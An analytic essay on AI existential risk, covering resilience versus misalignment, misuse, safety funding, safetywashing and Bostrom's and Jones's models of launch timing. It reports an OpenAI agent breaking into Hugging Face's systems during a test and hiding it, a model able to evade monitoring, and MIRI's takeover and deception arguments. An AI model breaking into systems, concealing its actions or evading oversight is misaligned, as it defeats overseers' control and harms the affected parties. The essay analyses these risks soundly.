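In January 2026 the research project Imagining the Digital Future asked its contributors how societies could become more resilient as AI changes daily life. David Scott Krueger (2026), who co-wrote ARCHES, replied that the question assumed humans would still exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless humanity changes course, and he thinks extinction could be more likely than not. If it happens, he writes, "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless". He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI, because he doesn't believe anything else can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

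*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a fuller argument, using the chess program Stockfish as an example. When an opponent blocks one of Stockfish's plans, the program switches to another and keeps playing to win. Companies want AI agents to be equally persistent because long tasks are full of obstacles. But a superhuman AI with the wrong goal would also treat people who got in its way as obstacles, and if they patched a server or locked a laboratory, it would look for another route.

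MIRI expects AI to have the wrong goals because developers train it on its behaviour and can't check which goals produce it. Evolution similarly selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting other things, such as sugar. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

Krueger's remark is true if humanity dies out, but nobody knows yet whether it will. Let m be the chance that a misaligned superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, and r the chance that people cause one by misusing AI. If the two are independent, then:

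chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)

With m at 50% and r at 10%, the total is 55%. Resilience that halved r would cut the total to 52.5%, while lowering m to 45% would cut it to 50.5%. If m were 90%, as MIRI believes, halving r would only cut the total from 91% to 90.5%. So people who share Krueger's view have a good reason to put most of their effort into misalignment, but resilience has some value even on MIRI's numbers.

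Misuse may also become dangerous sooner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate path to extinction that doesn't require AI as capable as a human. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to end the world in the 1990s. Police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, largely because its members carried them out poorly. AI could supply the competence they lacked, but clean air or controls on laboratory equipment would still hinder such attacks.

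Weaker AI systems may also fail in ways that people notice and can respond to. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what it had done. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that in August OpenAI said it was slowing the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI could not have responded this way to an AI that nobody could stop. But the extra time was short, since OpenAI unveiled Astra, its most capable model yet, on 3 September.

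MIRI warns that such incidents can also mislead people. The first AIs that try to deceive their developers are bad at it, so observers may conclude that deception isn't a serious threat. Training an AI to stop showing warning signs may also teach it to hide them. Defences that buy time are therefore useful only if people use that time to work on alignment or on an agreement to stop.

Resilience would be necessary under Krueger's ban too. The ban would stop companies from building stronger AI, but criminals could still use existing models, so hospitals would still have to patch their computers.

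### Does useful work bring dangerous AI closer?

In 2022, researchers used an AI designed to find medicines to look for poisons instead. As Swoboda and colleagues recount, it produced thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any already known. This didn't require a new kind of AI, because a model that can predict which molecules are toxic can be used to find them as well as avoid them.

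Nielsen thinks any deep understanding of nature brings both benefits and dangers. Quantum mechanics led to modern semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons, and he doesn't think humanity could have had the benefits without the weapons. He worries that there might be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most people. An AI that greatly sped up science could find such a recipe centuries sooner than humans would on their own.

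Nielsen thinks safeguards on the AI would not solve this, because other people can remove them. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to give far more help to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen also points out that armed forces are unlikely to accept a model that withholds dangerous knowledge from them. He therefore worries most about how much power AI gives people, and less about whether a particular AI obeys its developer.

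For this reason, Nielsen also criticises much alignment research. His main example is training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, and ChatGPT's success helped start a very expensive race towards superintelligence. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He calls this a very strong statement and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

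The best reply is that some company would probably have found a way to fix rude and unreliable chatbots even if alignment researchers had refused to help, because such chatbots are hard to sell. In a 2023 essay defending his reasons for the work, Christiano argued in part that holding it back would have hidden what models could already do, so that progress came later but more abruptly. Nobody can test how much his method sped up AI progress, if at all.

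The charge of adding to existential risk is also weaker against most beneficial applications than against alignment research. A clinic that uses an existing model to sort its scans adds a little to the developer's income but doesn't teach anyone how to build a stronger model. Training a new general model for biology is much riskier.

Nielsen distinguishes helpful work from harmful work by asking whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds up defences and institutions elsewhere in society. Clean air, DNA screening and money for open-source maintainers all count as helpful. He supports Buterin's d/acc and differential technological development, although he admits that he can't see a complete plan for making them succeed. His objection to useful AI therefore also supports much of the work on resilience.

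But his test gives the wrong answer about protecting AI models' weights. Only the companies that hold the weights can do most of that work, and it makes their products more secure and so more valuable. Yet a thief who copied the weights could spread the kind of power Nielsen fears.

### Would the money have gone to existential safety?

The OpenAI Foundation is a good case for this question because it funds both kinds of work and has far more money than most charities. This table shows the main sums it announced in 2026.

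| Area | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million to begin with | Siddarth and Zaremba |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | Zaremba |
| Public health data | More than $125 million | Mahajan and Trefethen |
| First life sciences grants, including Alzheimer's | $100 million | Zaremba |
| Community organisations | $50 million | OpenAI Foundation |

Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* reports the largest sum, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), which lists 163 recipients, reports the smallest. The sums total about $655 million, of which about a fifth goes to resilience. When Zaremba gave the resilience figure in June, the foundation was still finalising the grants, and he did not say how much would go to model safety, the area closest to existential-safety work.

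Other funders spend much more on preventing AI catastrophes. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. It also increased its biosecurity grants from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million by that point in 2026.

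Manifund (2026), a charity that runs a grants platform, lists what the main AI safety funders expect to give. Its figures for 2026 add up to nearly $1.9 billion, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, compared with about $570 million in 2025. These totals are rough. Manifund may count some money twice because some funders give to one another, and it puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending at $409 million, about a sixth more than Coefficient Giving's own figure. But such errors are too small to explain the growth. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017.

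Funding for existential safety has therefore grown alongside funding for beneficial uses. One may still take money from the other, since safety funding might have grown even faster without the competition. Whether it does depends on how each funder would otherwise have spent the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86% of its 2025 money to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. If it started paying for drug research, the money would probably come out of its AI safety funding.

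Most of the OpenAI Foundation's money for Alzheimer's and jobs would probably not have gone to existential safety otherwise. The foundation had no large safety budget to divert. Observer (2026) reports that it gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, including two AI safety grants totaling just under $2 million. Its new wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI, worth around $130 billion in March 2026, and it had already pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* notes that the $25 billion pledge had no time frame.

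The foundation's board could still move the $250 million for jobs to model safety, which would raise the total Manifund expects for 2026 by about 13%. The foundation might struggle to spend such a large sum well at first. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises for a "founding grantmaker" to run these grants, find people who could start new organisations and help design the programme's strategy.

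Experienced people may therefore be scarcer than money. The advertisement asks for at least three years in AI safety, and anyone who qualifies could probably do useful research instead. But beneficial applications don't always compete for the same people. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the foundation's disease programme, came from overseeing science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, so his move didn't take anyone away from alignment research.

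New donors would ease the competition for funding. The Hewlett Foundation is spending $100 million over five years on the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, including protecting hospitals and power grids. Its president calls progress and safety "natural complements" (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). But *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) finds that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big AI safety funders have long been in the field.

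In September 2026 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said he expected people who got rich from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI completed their planned share listings. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that if groups that investigate AI companies come to depend on these fortunes, they will have less money for that work whenever the companies' share prices fall. One such group is Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. It was one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agent broke into Hugging Face.

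### Have governments turned from safety to benefits?

The evidence for distraction is stronger in international politics. Britain called the first global meeting on AI, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Governments there signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In February 2026 India held the AI Impact Summit, which focused much more on economic development and sharing AI's benefits.

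The focus of the summits clearly moved from safety towards benefits, but the benefits may not have caused this. The United States had a new government that disliked regulation, many countries were afraid of falling behind, and each host had its own priorities. A government that wanted fewer rules could have found other reasons to talk less about safety.

Some work on AI's risks also continued when they got less attention at summits. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the institute later set up the Alignment Project, which funds research. A scientific report on AI's risks, which governments had agreed to commission at Bletchley, came out before both the Paris and the Delhi summits. But research grants can't replace an agreement between governments, which the ban Krueger wants would require.

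### Can companies pass off ordinary products as safety?

Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues made this suspicion precise in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of dozens of AI models, they combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one number for general ability. Then they checked how closely this number correlated with the models' scores on various "safety" tests.

Scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. A company could therefore build a bigger model, get a higher safety score and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work. But more capable models generally did worse on a test for dangerous knowledge, because they had more of it, so a company could not improve that score just by making its model more capable.

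Companies can stretch the word "safety" to cover more of what they sell. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was critical to shift how the world thinks about safety "to include a resilience-style approach". Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion* quotes his hope for "a new kind of AI safety". Two months later OpenAI gave vetted developers and American government partners wider access to GPT-Rosalind, its AI model for biology, to help them prepare for pandemics. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* appeared among its product news and presented the release as building on its "safety and resilience work".

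In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help water utilities, power companies, community banks and others defend their computers. The commitment took the form of training, technical support and cheaper access to OpenAI's own security tools, rather than cash. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and was under scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI announced the programme on the same day as Astra, the model that can try to evade monitoring.

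A discount on a company's own product may cost it much less than the headline figure. If OpenAI valued access at $100 and spent $30 to provide it, $1 billion of free access would cost it $300 million. Some of the users might also become paying customers later. These prices are hypothetical, because The Straits Times does not report how OpenAI calculated the sum.

The help is still useful. A small water company that repairs its control system is harder to attack whatever OpenAI's motives were, and a business that profits from defending people has a reason to keep doing it. But such a programme is not evidence that Astra is under control, which is a separate problem.

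Outsiders could check both claims if OpenAI offered the tools to some utilities a few months before others and published how many attacks succeeded in each group. Funders can also avoid favouring one company's products. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, lets the community organisations it funds use any AI tool or none.

Nielsen suspects that AI companies also benefit from presenting alignment as the main part of safety. They already have a commercial reason to pay for alignment work, because customers want AI that does what they ask. Rules that stopped dangerous knowledge from spreading would bring them no such income. Safetywashing can therefore involve genuine alignment research as well as ordinary products.

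### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of AI companies think that existential risk is itself the distraction. Swoboda and colleagues found this view mostly in newspapers and blogs and wrote it out as a formal argument, so that they could examine each part:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, makes companies talk about future risks, and leads politicians to focus their laws on future AI.
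2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms of today's AI.

Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts people from those harms.

They find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives have long influenced policy too, usually while playing down the dangers of their products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws against present harms such as deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks.

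The second premise fails if attention to one danger also draws attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. They accept that some conflicts exist. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend time cleaning training data, which may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They still judge the argument "largely unsupported".

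Their evidence is limited mostly to 2023 and 2024, and it can't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Still, people who say one subject distracts from another ought to show that it does, and the examples from California suggest that it doesn't.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, makes a more careful version of the charge. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously. But they object to multiplying even a tiny chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, because the result outweighs any present harm, including violations of human rights. They think this calculation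 makes guesses look like measurements. They also think it suits AI companies, because preventing a distant catastrophe doesn't threaten today's profits.

Müller and Spielkamp are right that the probabilities are personal judgements. When MIRI says 90% and other researchers say almost zero, the numbers mainly show how much they disagree. But the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today means about 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of work.

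Müller and Spielkamp also describe how present harms could become existential. Violations of rights could weaken democracy, and weaker democracies might fail to cooperate when a much greater danger appears. This is plausible, but like the claim that better harvests prevent an AI catastrophe, it would need evidence for every step. They say that the neglect of such causal chains needs more research. Protecting people's rights is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce existential risk.

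The best direct test of the distraction charge is a 2025 *PNAS* paper by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed some participants news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias, and still others headlines about its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

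In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The sample was large, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. But reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and even if people can worry about both risks at once, a parliament may only have time to pass a law on one of them.

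### Does good news about AI make people worry less?

Neither the experiments' main result nor the analysis by Swoboda and colleagues answers the reverse question of whether AI's benefits distract people from existential risk. Nielsen thinks they will. He expects AI to bring new medicines and materials, and people to solve many of its early problems as they arise. He thinks each success will make those who warn of extinction look wrong and make siding with the optimists more attractive, socially and financially. Yet solving many small problems wouldn't prove that people could handle a sudden large one. Before the first atomic bomb exploded, Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that it would never go off.

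Beneficial uses could also make people more worried about existential risk. A report that AI has cured a disease, for example, may persuade them that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

Researchers could test how beneficial uses affect attitudes to existential risk by showing one group of people stories about AI's medical successes over several months, and another group stories about something else. They should then ask both groups how worried they are, and also whether they would support a pause in AI development or public money for alignment research, because politicians are more likely to respond to what voters want them to do than to general unease.

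## Are the benefits a reason to build advanced AI faster?

Hearing about AI's benefits may also make people want more powerful AI sooner. Supporters of faster development often argue that if AI could cure cancer, each year of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the most detailed case. About 62 million people die each year, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A patient who waits for surgeons to get better at the operation may die before having it.

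Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in 2003. His paper "Astronomical Waste" argued that anyone who counts future people equally should put safety far ahead of speed. The paper assumed an even larger loss from delay, because if humanity could one day fill other galaxies with people living happy lives, each year's delay would lose an enormous number of those lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, whereas extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 10 million years.

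The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they count different people. The 2003 conclusion depends on counting everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 paper counts only people alive now, nearly all of whom will die within a century unless medicine changes dramatically. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

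### How much safety must a year's delay buy?

Suppose that 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, and that advanced AI would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived. This assumption is extreme, and it favours speed as much as possible. A year's delay would cost 60 million lives, so the delay has to reduce the expected deaths from extinction by at least that many:

break-even cut in extinction risk = 60 million/8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

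If delaying advanced AI by a year lowers existential risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay saves more of the people now alive than die because of it. The threshold depends on what AI can do and which people one counts.

| What AI would do | What one counts | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| End all deaths | Lives of people now alive | 0.75 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | Lives of people now alive | 0.075 points |
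| Give each person who would have died ten more years | Years of life for people now alive | 0.15 points |
| End all deaths | People now alive and 100 billion future people | 0.06 points |

Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the threshold, because most people who die are old. If AI could give ten more years to everyone who dies in a given year, delaying it by a year would lose 600 million years of life. Extinction would take about 50 years from the average person, the 40 that Bostrom assumes people have left plus the ten that AI would have added, so the threshold is 0.15 percentage points. But if AI made old people young again, they would lose as much by dying as anyone else, and the threshold would return to 0.75.

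The 100 billion future people are roughly those who would live over the next 1,000 years if the population stayed at 8 billion and everyone lived to 80. If each of them counted a tenth as much as a living person, the threshold would be about 0.33 points.

Whether a year's delay can reduce the risk this much depends on how dangerous AI is and how people use the time. If the risk is 20% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by two percentage points, which is well above every threshold in the table. If the risk is 1%, the same research lowers it by only 0.1 points, and on the most optimistic view of AI's benefits, the delay leads to more deaths than it prevents. Many disagreements about speed are therefore disagreements about risk. A year that companies spend making their models more capable might not reduce the risk at all.

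Delay could also do less harm than these figures indicate. If clinical trials determine when cures arrive, as they often do now, getting the AI a year later might delay the cures by less than a year.

### Bostrom's case for moving soon

The most striking number in Bostrom's paper is much larger than any of these. He supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, people now alive gain expected years of life when:

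(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure applies to the choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, while the 0.75-point threshold applies to the choice between launching now and launching a year later. Similarly, a heart patient might sensibly choose a very dangerous operation over none and still wait a month for a better surgeon.

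Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best wait, in years, is:

t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. By the formula, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk today is 5%, wait about eight months if it is 20%, and wait 9.4 years if it is 50%. An early launch can also be best when safety work progresses slowly, because waiting then reduces the risk only a little.

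But one of his assumptions leads him to overstate how many people would die during a short wait. To get an average of 40 remaining years of life, he gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a population of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, since most people die late in life. With the real rate of 0.75%, the best wait at a 20% risk rises from eight months to about 11 years. That is probably too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait in a better model would probably still be years rather than months.

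Bostrom also finds that the wait in the same example rises to 2.6 years if people value the near future more, discounting each later year by 3%. The wait gets shorter if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer. The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may have no other chance of a longer life, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer system.

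Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach AGI quickly, then pause before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so a pause of months or a few years would be most useful then. This is a reason to build the dangerous system sooner, but also a reason not to rush its release. The plan requires a system that is safe enough to study and a developer that is able to pause despite competition, and Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart.

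He worries more than many safety researchers do about pauses going wrong. A ban might exempt armed forces and so move AI research into secret military programmes. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, and AI might then advance suddenly when the pause ended. These are real dangers, but most depend on how governments design the pause.

### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Bostrom's argument depends on longer lives. Faster economic growth is the other large benefit that people expect from advanced AI, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk it could justify. In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as:

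yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. An average American's year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 they consume in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained. If the risk were 2%, the loss would be 12% and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but they show how much a small difference in risk can matter.

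As people get richer, extra money benefits them less and staying alive becomes more valuable, so eventually they should stop using the AI. How soon depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls. This table shows Jones's results for a 1% yearly existential risk.

| What doubling a person's income does | Years of AI use | Rise in income | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds the same amount of well-being | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
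| Halves the distance to a maximum level of well-being | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| Cuts the distance to that maximum to a quarter | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

A one-in-three chance of extinction is therefore acceptable only if money keeps its value to people even when they are extremely rich. The simple model also assumes that incomes would not grow without the AI. Tom Houlden's extension, *The AI Dilemma*, allows for ordinary growth, which weakens the case for taking large risks.

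Jones's fuller model includes growth of 2% a year without AI and treats the danger as a one-time risk at the start. Under the well-being assumption in the middle row of the table, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% to get growth of 10% a year. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich, the limit would rise only to 7.1%, because well-being would already be close to its maximum.

Longer lives change the result far more. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 years to 200, and the acceptable risk with 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Extra income can't raise well-being above its maximum, but a person who lives twice as long can enjoy that maximum for twice as many years. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units". Medicine is therefore a much better reason than wealth for taking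 risks with AI, so it matters that AI has so far done more to speed up drug design than to show which drugs will work in patients.

One of Jones's results seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste". When he gives the future more weight and AI lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because his model compares using AI now with never using it. Refusing AI would then deny longer lives to every future generation. If people could get the same cures from a safer system 20 years later, most future generations would lose nothing from the delay. Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

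In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use for the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, he finds that spending at least 1% of national output on safety each year is justified in most of his scenarios. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. The average justified spending across his simulations is over 8%. These results count only people now alive, so someone who rejects any duty to future generations can still want far more safety work. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies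 much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious than Jones about building the technology at all. "p(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster. They break it into four probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work better than people arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that an AI with good goals later needs correcting but can't be corrected (p₄). Then:

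p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four terms are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. The last term allows for a disaster long after an apparently successful launch, which Jones's single gamble leaves out.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk of extinction. If the risk could not be reduced to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop advanced AI at all. They get the opposite result only if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer. Because their model measures well-being by consumption, it provides a strong argument against hurrying for the sake of growth but a weaker one against hurrying for the sake of cures.

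They also assume that explosive growth would require people to hand over decisions to AI, because human decisions are too slow. If so, the use of AI that creates the most wealth would also be the most dangerous. Medical advances need not require people to give up control in this way, because a doctor can still decide whether to prescribe a drug that AI designed.

### Who may take the gamble?

Unlike a heart patient, who can refuse surgery, most people would have no say in whether a company launches a superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He thinks requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also expects most people to reject even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living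 to 1,000. Nobody has established this, but surveys could test it.

Bostrom's basic calculation also counts a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, because extinction would also end families, cultures and everything people hoped to leave behind. Jones mentions the same limitation in his own model and says correcting it could lower the acceptable risk.

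Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the discussion site LessWrong raised the related objection that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people is only one part of a sensible moral view and that he was studying that part separately. Another reader defended the focus on people now alive, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad. However, people who have few children can still care what happens to other people's children.

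The people who decide when to launch advanced AI may also be unusually willing to take risks. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company executives to decide, perhaps under pressure from rivals. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that selfish decision-makers would accept bigger risks than would be best for humanity. If better safety methods made a launch look less dangerous, they might launch sooner, which would undo some of the gain in safety.

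### Do the benefits need the riskiest systems?

These calculations assume that the benefits and the danger come from the same AI systems. The Future of Life Institute disagrees, arguing that AI can provide most of what people want from it, including better health, scientific discoveries and personal tutors, without becoming superintelligent. It wants companies to build AI for particular purposes like these, and it wants a moratorium on superintelligence for at least 15 years.

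The break-even point depends heavily on whether the institute is right. If only superintelligence could prevent deaths, and it would prevent all of them, a 15-year moratorium would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 11 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. If specialised AI could prevent nine-tenths of those deaths during the moratorium, a cut of about one point would be enough.

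Success in medicine is a reason to be more patient about superintelligence, although people often cite it as a reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, even without AGI. He estimates that people would then face less risk of dying in those 50 years than they now face in ten. He considers such a breakthrough more likely if AGI is still decades away.

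Microsoft says it wants to build AI that falls between ordinary specialised systems and an unrestricted superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes very capable systems that mostly work in one domain, have limited freedom to act and stay under human control. He expects such systems to be easier to contain. His main example is MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal, compared with about 20% for human doctors. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real hospital.

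MAI-DxO is less specialised than it sounds, because it works by coordinating general-purpose language models. A hospital could limit the product to diagnosis, but the general models had to be built first, and others can use them for other things. Much of the recent progress in cyber defence, including Project Glasswing, also relies on general-purpose models. AlphaFold is a better example of a system with narrow abilities, since it can't plan an attack.

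Many benefits therefore depend on general models, but not necessarily on more powerful ones. MAI-DxO got its result with models from 2025, and clean indoor air needs hardly any AI. The institute's claim is strongest for benefits like these, which people could get by making better use of existing systems. It is much weaker for reversing ageing, because nobody knows whether specialised AI could achieve that.

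Competition could defeat either approach. Suleyman admits that developers may be able to build less safe kinds of superintelligence faster, and that preventing this would require companies and governments to cooperate. He also says that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could keep control of a system that continually improves itself.

Some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, worry that humanity might never build advanced AI. They argue that without it, people might never learn to prevent every engineered plague or asteroid strike, or to settle other planets. Humanity could survive for a very long time and still achieve only a tiny part of what was possible. Such a permanent standstill would fit the definition of an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.

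This is a good argument against a permanent ban, if progress would stop without advanced AI, but not an argument for speed, because a civilisation that waits 50 years can still have almost all of its future. The danger is that a temporary ban becomes permanent, which Bostrom also fears. Suppose that AI carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe today, that a moratorium would halve that risk, and that never building AI would be as bad as extinction. The chance of a good future is then 80% without the moratorium and 90% with it, if the moratorium ends. The moratorium would be worth having if the chance of it becoming permanent was below about 11%. The Future of Life Institute wants provable safety and a worldwide process of public consent before its moratorium ends, and nobody knows how long either would take.
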